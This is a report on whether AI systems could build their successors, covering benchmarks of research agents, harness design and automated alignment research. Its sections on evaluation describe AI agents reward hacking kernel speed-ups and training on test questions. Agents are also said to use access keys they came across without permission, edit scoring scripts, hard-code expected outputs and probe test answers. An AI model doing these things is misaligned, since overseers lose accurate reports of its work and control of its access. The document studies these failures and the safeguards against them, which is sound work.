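# Whether AI Systems Will Design Their Successors, and the Human Skills Left in Hardware and Data Work

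## What it takes to build a successor model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day; the best-known examples are the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that together turn an input, usually text, into an output. Engineers build a training process that adjusts these parameters automatically, and most of the labour goes into building that process, supplying its data and checking the results.

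AI systems now do part of this labour, which raises the question of whether they could do all of it and produce a successor, a model more capable than the one that helped to build it. This prospect is usually called recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which then does the same, and so on. The word "self" can mislead. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can include AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, and no single program has to rewrite its own code. The loop is recursive if the gains from one round make the next round more productive.

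### The stages of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. This is a fair description of the work inside an AI company, but it leaves out the earlier work of making and delivering the chips.

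Hardware involves more manual work than any other stage. Training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly from Nvidia, though some are custom designs such as Google's. Chip designers spend years on a new generation before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. There, process engineers and technicians take each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps over several months. Other people build the data centre, negotiate its connection to the power grid, lay the cables and replace failed parts.

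The next ingredient is data. Developers gather text, code and images from the web, books and licensed collections, then remove duplicates and junk and decide how much of each kind to use. Some data has to come from people who produce it for training, such as doctors or programmers on contract who write example answers or grade a model's attempts. AI models also generate a growing amount of synthetic data. Data engineers run the systems that collect and process the data, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough to use.

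In initial training, or pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragment slightly more probable, and the process repeats over trillions of fragments. A large run takes weeks or months and costs too much to repeat casually, so researchers first run many small experiments to choose the network's structure and training settings, and extrapolate the results to the full size. During the run, engineers watch for crashes and for signs that the model is not learning properly.

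Pretraining produces a model that continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into one that follows instructions and solves tasks. The model learns partly by imitating good answers but, in recent systems, more by trial and error. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains the main technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its work and gives an answer that a program can check. When the answer is right, the next round of training makes that kind of writing more likely. Salvaggio credits the method with much of the recent improvement in mathematics and coding, where programs can check answers. People design the tasks and the scoring, decide how the model should behave, and look for cases where it scores well without doing the task.

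Evaluation means testing the model during training and before release, using standard benchmarks, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and comparisons with the previous model. Staff pick the tests, decide whether a score reflects a real ability, and approve or block the release. The weaknesses they find also shape the plans for the next model.

The stages overlap but run at very different speeds. A better model can improve next week's post-training code, but it cannot add chips to a data centre until a factory has made them. The chips now reaching data centres come from designs that engineers began years ago.

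### Three claims under one name

The prediction that AI will build its successors can mean that AI will help people build the next model, that it will do all the research while people keep making the hardware, or that it will do everything, including manufacturing. People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for all three, but the evidence for them differs greatly.

AI already helps to build its successors, but people still set the direction. Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was adding to its codebase. Research agents, which plan, write and run code with little human help, carry out whole experiments. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that AI can optimise small parts of its own software, such as code that governs how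 fast a model trains, but that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

Full automation of research would remove that last role. AI systems would pick the problems, design the model, prepare the data, run the training and evaluate the product, while people supplied chips, buildings and electricity. This is what AI companies usually have in mind. Anthropic writes of a system that could design and develop its own successor autonomously "given enough compute", so its description doesn't require AI to take over the hardware industry. The company also concedes that chip fabrication or the expansion of power grids might be the real limit on progress.

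The companies' safety policies set similar thresholds, based on automating or speeding up AI development. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), Anthropic's policy has a threshold that is met when AI can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or when automated research sharply accelerates development. Google DeepMind's threshold is met when AI can fully automate a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI looks, among other things, for sustained improvement across model generations in one fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. A company could meet any of these thresholds without any change in staffing at chip factories.

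The claim that includes factories also has defenders. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving systems for more than three decades, argued to Schlak that robots that learn to operate machines and tools could build more of their own kind, and that a "civilization of machines" would follow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies as things AI systems might improve for the next generation. Improving a manufacturing process could mean only designing it, though, which is desk work, unlike running it.

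Evidence that AI assists people does little to establish the larger claims. A company whose AI writes four fifths of its code has strong evidence of assistance, some evidence that research might one day run by itself, and almost none about factories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly asks anyone who discusses autonomous self-improvement to specify how much human involvement remains and where. The same caution applies to sceptics. If no robot were able to wire a data centre for twenty years, the claim about factories would be wrong, but a company with chips already installed could still hand the research it runs on them to AI.

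### Good's argument, and the first machines that designed models

The idea that machines could design their successors goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

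Good's premise is about design, and he assumes that someone or something will build what the machine designs. His argument therefore supports the claim about research much better than the claim about factories. It also doesn't establish how fast the improvement would be. Each machine might design a better one but find the next improvement harder than the last, in which case the "explosion" would be a long period of slowing progress. Salvaggio, who quotes the passage, argues that progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers, where models have gained most, does not show that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

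In a narrow way, machines have been designing models for years. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software tries many learning algorithms and settings on a dataset and keeps the combination that works best. Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the structure of a network. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had one network propose designs for others. Their system trained each proposed network on an image-recognition task and used its accuracy as the reward for the proposing network, so later proposals improved. It tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics chips at a time.

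People had chosen the building blocks, the task and the score. More importantly, the process produced a classifier of small images, which could not help design the next network. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a classification from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, under which neural architecture search is weak recursive self-improvement because it optimises within a fixed framework, with inevitably diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement also improves the capacity to improve, and on the same assessment, no deployed system has convincingly achieved it. Language models, however, can write code and run experiments, so a better model can, at least in principle, be a better researcher.

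### A five-level scale

In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which proposes a way to grade how far a system has taken over its own improvement. Part of their motive, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, is the hope that self-improvement can contain the rising cost of developing new models.

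At Level 1, according to The Rundown AI's summary, AI carries out upgrades that people have designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, AI takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers by level and placed 75.4% in Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) in Level 5. They consider coding the clearest route to the higher levels because tests give immediate feedback on software changes, while feedback in robotics or medicine is slow and expensive.

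The 29 papers at the top level are classified by which decisions their systems control, and a system can control its improvement process without being good at improving that process. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined a separate collection of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure. Only 4 of the 26 tested this directly, by giving the old and new procedures the same starting system and the same budget and comparing what each produced. In the other 22, the new procedure may have looked better only because it started with a better system or had a larger budget.

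The term "recursive self-improvement" is also somewhat loose about what is being improved. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about reusable skills for robots, notes that researchers on software agents now use it for loops that rewrite a model's prompts, tools or memory but leave the model itself frozen. Such a loop may be very useful, but it improves the harness, the software around a model, and does not produce a successor model. The paper places its own method on the first three levels of a five-level scale with the same top and bottom levels, which it credits to Duan and colleagues, and does not claim the fifth.

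The Rundown AI reports that even at Level 5, the scale allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. A Level 5 system could also run entirely on chips that people design, make and install.

### Amdahl's law

Even if AI does nearly everything else, the remaining human tasks can limit how quickly a successor model is built. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that cannot use additional processors limit how much those processors can speed it up. The same reasoning applies to any job in which some steps get faster and others do not.

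Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share *p* of it becomes *s* times faster and now takes *p*/*s*. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The new total is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work on a new model 10 times faster. The whole job then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes about 5.3 times faster. The 10% of the work that AI didn't speed up now takes more than half of the time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only 10 times faster.

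If AI does 90% of the work of building a successor model, 10 times faster than people would, there are two ways to speed up the project further. Making AI 100 times faster at its share raises the overall speed-up to about 9.2. Extending its share to 99% at the original speed gives the same speed-up, but also raises the maximum that faster AI could achieve from 10 to 100. Once AI is fast, taking over another human task can therefore matter more than further speed.

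Anthropic's 80% figure should not be used as *p* in the formula, because it is a share of code and *p* is a share of time. Writing code is only part of people's work. They also read, discuss, plan, review and wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work in a fixed order, but organisations can rearrange their work. Anthropic makes roughly this argument, saying that direction-setting is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so people could spend most of their time on it and each steer far more research than before. Even under Amdahl's law, if direction-setting takes 9% of the time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the speed-up is about 11 times; at 1%, it is 100 times. But these figures assume that waiting is eliminated too, and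 a training run that occupies a data centre for two months will still take that long unless someone finds a more efficient way to train or installs more chips.

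## How AI agents do machine learning engineering

Machine learning engineering is the work of turning data and a goal into a trained model. It involves writing code to prepare the data, choosing a type of network and its settings, running the training, and working out why the model performs worse than it should. A program can usually score the finished model, so AI's progress at this work is easier to measure than its progress at most other parts of building a successor.

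### The loop

A research agent works by trial and error. For example, one task in MLE-bench, a collection of old data-science competitions, is to name a dog's breed from a photograph. The agent first reads the task description, the scoring formula and the files, which in some tests include a working program to improve on. It then proposes a change, such as starting from a network that has already learned to recognise other objects. It writes and runs the code, and if the code crashes, it reads the error message and tries to fix the error.

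Once the code works, it trains a network on most of the labelled photographs and uses it to predict the breeds in the rest. The share of correct predictions is the validation score. If the new program beats the best one so far, the agent keeps it; otherwise it usually goes back to an earlier version. The agent can use the result in either case to decide what to try next. The cycle repeats until the time or money runs out.

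The evaluators withhold some labelled examples from the agent and use them at the end as a test set to score its chosen program. They need this separate set because the agent has made dozens of attempts to raise the validation score, so that score is no longer a fair estimate of how the program will do on new photographs.

With small models, each attempt takes little computing time. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 research tasks on which a validation run takes at most 40 minutes on one graphics chip (GPU), so an agent could make 100 attempts in a few days.

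### Choosing what to try next

Weco AI's research agent, AIDE, organises its attempts as a tree. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version in which the agent can draft a new solution, debug one that crashed, or improve one that works. Each new program branches off the one it came from, and the highest-scoring program becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Under this rule, the agent may spend nearly its whole budget refining its first decent idea when a different approach would have scored higher.

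*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search, which maintains many programs at once. Eight language-model agents, each with its own GPU, draw on a shared population of programs. Whenever an agent is free, the system gives it one program to modify or, 15% of the time, two to combine.

The system favours high-scoring programs but can pick any of them. It ranks the *N* programs by score and picks the one at rank *r* with a probability proportional to (*N* − *r* + 1) raised to the power 1/*T*, where a low *T* favours the top-ranked programs. AIRA2 sets *T* to 0.2, so the power is 5. In a population of ten, the best program has a weight of 10⁵ and the second-best 9⁵. The system would pick the best about 45% of the time, the second-best about 27%, and one of the bottom five only about 2%.

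The simplest design leaves these decisions to the model. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave a model one session lasting the full 24 hours, with a command line, access to the files, and a few tools for submitting results, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. The harness does little more than prompt the model to continue whenever it stops.

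### How much the harness matters

In 2025, harness design clearly affected how well agents performed. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* reported that a better combination of search rule and operations raised an agent's rate of winning medals from 39.6% to 47.7% on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions in the benchmark. In many systems at the time, the model answered one prompt with one block of code, so the harness had to run the code, return any error message and keep track of earlier attempts.

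Newer models can do most of this themselves. Brilliantov and colleagues held the model, hardware and time fixed and varied one part of the harness at a time. By far the largest gain came from letting the model open files and run commands instead of replying in a chat. With that in place, the search rule made almost no difference. They compared continuing from the latest program, continuing from the best one, choosing with a formula that balances good programs against neglected ones, and starting afresh every time. The widest gap between these rules was 2.7 percentile points (the percentile is the share of human entries the agent beat), which was within the noise. The single long session won medals more often than any of these rules.

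Adding agents sometimes made results worse. On 14 tasks, a single session won medals in 55.7% of attempts, while three sessions that shared a machine and could message each other won them in 33.3%.

Brilliantov and colleagues then tested the plain session against four published harnesses on 30 tasks. With GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of competitions, while the best harness won them in 47.1%. Its model use cost about $12 per run, against $2 for one of the harnesses, because the model rereads its growing history at every turn. But renting the GPU for a day costs more than either. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses did slightly better than the plain session, though the difference was within the margin of error. That would fit the idea that a harness mostly makes up for what a weak model cannot do.

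Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared six agents using the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. There were no human competitors, and each agent tried to improve a published method. The score was the gain divided by the full range from the worst possible result to the best. A four-stage tree search averaged 0.193, and a hill-climber, which keeps a change only if the score rises, averaged 0.192. The hill-climber did well on tasks where many small changes helped and got stuck where few did. Another agent, which began as a hill-climber and broadened its search when it stopped improving, scored higher than both.

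Evolution did help AIRA2. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed it, the system's average percentile after 24 hours fell from 71.8 to 64.0. But without evolution, each worker began every attempt with no memory of the previous ones, while the single long session keeps its history. Both results make sense if an agent has to build on its earlier attempts and it matters little whether the harness or the model keeps the record. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 made more difference than evolution, raising the 24-hour figure from 71.8 to 81.5.

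The evidence is better for harnesses that give the model relevant knowledge. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a harness for post-training small models. A planning agent first consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists the training methods that might suit the task. The system then changes only one component per experiment, to isolate the effect of each change. With GLM-5.2, the harness scored 39.0 on a test of post-training, against 31.7 for the same model in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool. It also abandoned its first training strategy much more often, with a switching rate of 37.5% against 9.5%.

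Written guidance can also help. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could improve on the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on them by 10.4% on average, and by 20.1% when it also had instructions for generating ideas and managing experiments, along with scheduled checklists. This guidance changes which options the model considers and how carefully it keeps track of them, though the model still does the searching itself. Even strong models apparently still need help with both.

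Training a model for the job can improve its performance more than any of these harnesses. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on records of successful engineering sessions, then used reinforcement learning. Each completed experiment earned a reward, from −1 for a crash the model had caused to about 2 for a gold medal. The training excluded tasks that overlapped with MLE-bench Lite, but the model's medal rate on that benchmark still rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, level with much larger models. Developers can therefore build skill at machine learning engineering into the next model, which a self-improvement loop would need.

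### Scores and human baselines

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best model for a given dataset. An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. In the largest competitions, a bronze requires a place in the top 10%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best agent won medals in 16.9% of the competitions when the benchmark launched in October 2024, and that the best rate had risen to 64.4% by February 2026.

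The current best score on *MLE-Bench* depends on which entries and competitions one counts. The highest entry on the official leaderboard in spring 2026 scored 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged that their agent had used leaked test answers. The best entries without a known leak scored 61.3%. More recent results tend to cover only some of the competitions. Du and colleagues measured 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 22 easiest, and AIRA2 reached 76.7% after 72 hours on a set of 30 that were mostly harder.

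An agent that earns a medal might not have beaten the original competitors. Kaggle does not release its hidden test sets, so OpenAI made new ones from the public training data, and the agents' scores and the human scores come from different examples. The competitions are also old and public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of the winning solutions. The medal rate is a better guide to how much agents have improved than to how they compare with people.

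RE-Bench, released by the evaluation organisation METR in November 2024, compares agents with human experts more directly. It has only seven tasks, which METR built by hand, and 61 experts attempted them in eight-hour sessions. When both groups had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents ran on models from 2024 and gained little from extra time. AIRA2, using Gemini 3.1, was still improving slowly between its 24th and 72nd hours, although on different tasks.

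PostTrainBench is closer to the work of an AI company. The agent gets a small base model that has only been pre-trained, and has ten hours on one GPU to make it as good as possible at one of seven skills. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent gets no starter code, suggested strategy or human help. The evaluators compare its results with those of the publicly released versions that professional teams made from the same base models, which average 51.1%.

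The best agent scored 23.2% in the original *PostTrainBench* (2026) paper of March, and 27.9% in a later version. By November, according to *TrainExplorer*, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and TrainExplorer's own system 39.0%. Since the untrained base models score 7.5%, agents closed about 36% of the gap in March and 72% in November. The average hides large differences between skills:

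| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | TrainExplorer | Human-made versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short Python programs | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health conversations | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Open-ended chat | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |

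The agents already beat the professionals at function calling, where the correct output follows a strict format. They are furthest behind in open-ended chat and competition mathematics. The comparison is unfair to both sides. The agents had ten hours on one GPU, far less computing than a company would use. The professional teams had to make one model that was good at everything, while an agent could tune a separate copy for each test.

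Public scores may also understate what the strongest models can do. Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less effective on requests for frontier model development, such as building pre-training pipelines, and users are not told when this happens. Willison quotes the passage from the company's documentation in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. An outside tester who got a poor result on such a task could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or had been limited.

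### Making code run faster

Some of the largest gains are in making code run faster. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Clark lists the average speed-ups as 2.9 times in May 2025, 16.5 in November, 30 in February 2026 and 52 in April. Data Science Dojo reports 69.6 times for Claude Mythos 5, a later model. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

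Speed-ups multiply, so Claude's 52-times speed-up does not make it 13 times as good as the researcher, who reached 4 times. A 4-times speed-up is two doublings and a 52-times speed-up is 5.7. If every doubling took the same time, a person would need roughly 11 to 23 hours to reach 52 times. Later doublings are usually harder, so the real time is probably longer, and some people might never get there. Anthropic calls Claude's performance on this kind of work superhuman, which seems fair for a task with a fixed goal, but the code may have had far more room for improvement than the heavily optimised software that runs a frontier training job.

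Kernels are a more important target. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. A training run executes the same few kernels an enormous number of times, so faster kernels let a company get more training out of the chips it already has. Clark cites Meta's use of language models to write optimised kernels for its own infrastructure, and similar efforts for less common hardware such as Huawei's Ascend chips. There is no widely used kernel benchmark for measuring progress, but Clark notes that kernels suit AI unusually well because a program can easily check the result.

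Even so, agents can raise a score without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues had agents write kernels that ran fast in isolation, then measured how much of the speedup remained when the kernels were used to train three real networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if the speedup did not carry over. This happened in 55% of cases with a simple version of AIDE and 39% with Weco's own production agent.

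### Why automatic scores help, and how they mislead

In all these tests, people set the goal, and a program returns a score within minutes or hours. An agent can therefore try 100 ideas, for example, discard the 95 that fail, and keep the other five, without having to predict which will work. This is a considerable advantage because agents can write code much faster than people but may be worse at judging which ideas are worth trying.

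The same procedure also selects programs that score well by chance. Suppose 100 programs all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the agent measures each on its own random sample of 1,600 examples. Each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point, so the highest of the 100 scores will average about 82.5%. The agent will keep that program even though it is no better than the rest, and may then reject a better program that scores 82%.

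Earlier researchers found that agents' test results peaked and then got worse as the search for better programs went on. They blamed overfitting, in which a program learns the quirks of particular examples. The way agents evaluated their own programs seems to explain the decline. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced it when agents chose their own validation examples and reported their own scores. Sometimes a bug in an agent's scoring code gave a program a perfect score, and no correctly scored program could then replace it.

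They then split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring attempts and 10% for choosing the final program. They hid the answers to the last two portions from the agents and moved the scoring into a separate environment. With these changes, the average percentile rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours, while the self-scoring version stayed at about 56. Choosing the final program on fresh examples made hardly any difference, though it should have clearly improved the results if the agents had been overfitting to the scoring examples. Noisy scoring was therefore probably the main problem, although true overfitting could still appear in longer searches.

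Other high scores come from breaking the rules or exploiting a mistake in the test. PostTrainBench reports that agents trained on the test questions, submitted a model that someone else had already tuned, and used access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission. In one MLE-bench competition, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza will succeed, and one column of the data reveals the answer. The maintainers list several such leaks but have put off fixing them so that existing leaderboard entries remain comparable.

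Restricting what an agent can access does much to prevent cheating. In a pilot by Zhong and colleagues, agents working with scientific repositories as released gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported results only for a favourable part of the test set, and others changed the scoring script or wrote the expected outputs into their programs. In the main experiment, the agent had no access to the test data, and a second agent did the scoring. A third agent reviewed each run and found no misconduct. This auditor was also an AI model, so its finding would be weak evidence on its own, but auditors from three model families recognised every known case of cheating from the pilot, and human spot-checks agreed with their verdicts.

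The legitimate gains came mostly from routine changes. On each of the 20 scientific benchmarks, at least one agent beat the best published result, usually by tuning the learning rate, enlarging the network or swapping in a different standard component. Claude Opus, for example, nearly doubled accuracy at finding cones on the surface of Mars by replacing the system's object detector with another well-known one. Agents rarely made changes that drew on the science of the particular problem.

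### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites research agents

A research agent's harness is also code, so the same loop can run on the agent itself. In Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² experiment, an inner loop runs a research agent on a fixed set of tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms, with a fixed amount of money for each. The agent's results on hidden data are its grade. In an outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite. If the rewrite's grade beats the best so far, the system keeps it and starts the next round from it.

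Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of the simplified AIDE, seven of which were successive improvements. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. Every version had the same budget, so the improvement could not have come from a larger one.

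The final agent no longer always built on its highest-scoring program. It divided its attempts among five general strategies, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites, and favoured those that had worked. Every five steps, it tried to improve the best program with a different strategy. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made them 7 to about 50 times smaller and left money for more attempts. Other additions had no effect, such as a new rule for choosing the final program that never changed the choice. One rewrite patched a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The repair was fair, but it also showed that the agent's code could alter how its work was scored.

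The gains carried over to new tasks. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on MLE-bench, FML-bench, a set of programming contests and a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the original set. The version from step 47 beat the final one on two of these four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere. The rate of reward hacking on kernels fell from 55% to 32%, even though kernels were not used in the grading.

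Before the run, people chose the tasks, the budgets, the grading method and the rule for accepting a rewrite. They also chose the two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer loop and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one. Neither model changed during the run, so the experiment improved only the harness. If Brilliantov and colleagues are right that strong models gain little from elaborate search, the new search policy might help a frontier model less than it helps Gemini 3 Flash.

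The agent doing the rewriting also stayed the same throughout. It was Weco's production agent, and the improved versions never took over its job. To find out whether they could do it better, Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate comparison, which they call an ignition test. The version from step 47 and the production agent each drove three new runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. Most studies claiming a better improvement procedure leave out this kind of direct test. The runs ended at average grades of 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent reached that level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that the researchers judged the result inconclusive, and they could not afford enough further runs to settle it.

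## Choosing research problems and judging results

An agent that can run any experiment still needs someone to choose which one to run. For the tasks in the last section, people had already picked the problem and written the scoring program. In research, someone must first choose a question and decide what would count as an answer, then later decide whether to believe the result and whether to continue. Skill at these decisions is research judgement, which researchers often call taste.

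Anthropic compares choosing research problems and judging results to the top of a career ladder. New employees carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced ones are given a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude can often work at the middle level. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else, and it found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. But the crashes had already made the problem obvious, and everyone would know when it was solved.

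AI companies do not seem to have handed research priorities or spending decisions to AI agents. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment in which METR looked at agents inside four frontier companies and saw no sign of any company doing so.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents did everything between the choice of problem and the final score. The problem comes from AI safety, where people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model teach a strong one. The weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up nearly as good as if it had learned from correct answers.

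In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% when trained on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 97%. Their work took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000.

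The comparison gave the agents several advantages. They could invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones, and they worked far more hours. They could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so the 97% partly comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the result that happened to score highest. Others worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked them, the agents found new ones.

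The best method was still a real improvement, because it also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was 0.5 points, small enough that it could be noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one way of extracting the model's own assessment of each answer.

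People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these directions, a second team of nine agents soon settled on the same few approaches, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. The agents did much worse when Claude drew up a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because they committed to ideas that sounded principled but didn't work. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Clark writes that the true question is when machines can propose their own research directions effectively, because this would remove the only meaningful role a person played in the project.

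A follow-up in August suggests that for some problems they already can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. They also paid 28 researchers experienced in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

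However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each winning agent method was the best of about 150. In a fairer test of direction-setting, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents different human directions did not help either, though it had in April. The newer agents began with a shared survey of the published literature, which may have served the same purpose as the human directions. The problems were also well studied and had ready-made benchmarks, which makes a good direction easier to find.

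One experiment in the follow-up came closer to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 took an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct all ten behaviours by writing training data. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. People provided the audit, the list of behaviours and the rules for rejecting a bad solution.

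### The next-step comparison

Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement with that of its own researchers, using records of real work from January to March 2026. The researchers had been using Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

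Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions beat that move only about 20% of the time.

The way Anthropic selected the moments would produce a gap like this even if the model and the researcher were equally good. Suppose each independently proposes a good step half the time, and the judge prefers a good step to a bad one and picks at random when both are good or both are bad. When the researcher's step was bad, the model wins 75% of the time, because it wins whenever its own step is good and half the time when its step is also bad. When the researcher's step was good, the model wins only 25% of the time, because it loses whenever its own step is bad and wins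 half the time when its step is also good. So one can't conclude from the 64% that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, or from the 20% that Claude is far worse.

How often the model would win overall depends on how common detours are. If every moment belonged to one of Anthropic's two groups, about 68% would have to be detours for the model to win half the time. If 10% were detours, it would win about 24% of the time. Real sessions also contain many moments that fit neither group, which Anthropic did not sample. A researcher also could not ask Claude to take over just at the detours, because they are recognisable only afterwards.

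The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments, but it is only about twice the difference that chance would typically produce with samples this small. Also, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to imagine where they would have led, while already knowing the result of the person's step.

### Whole projects without a fixed score

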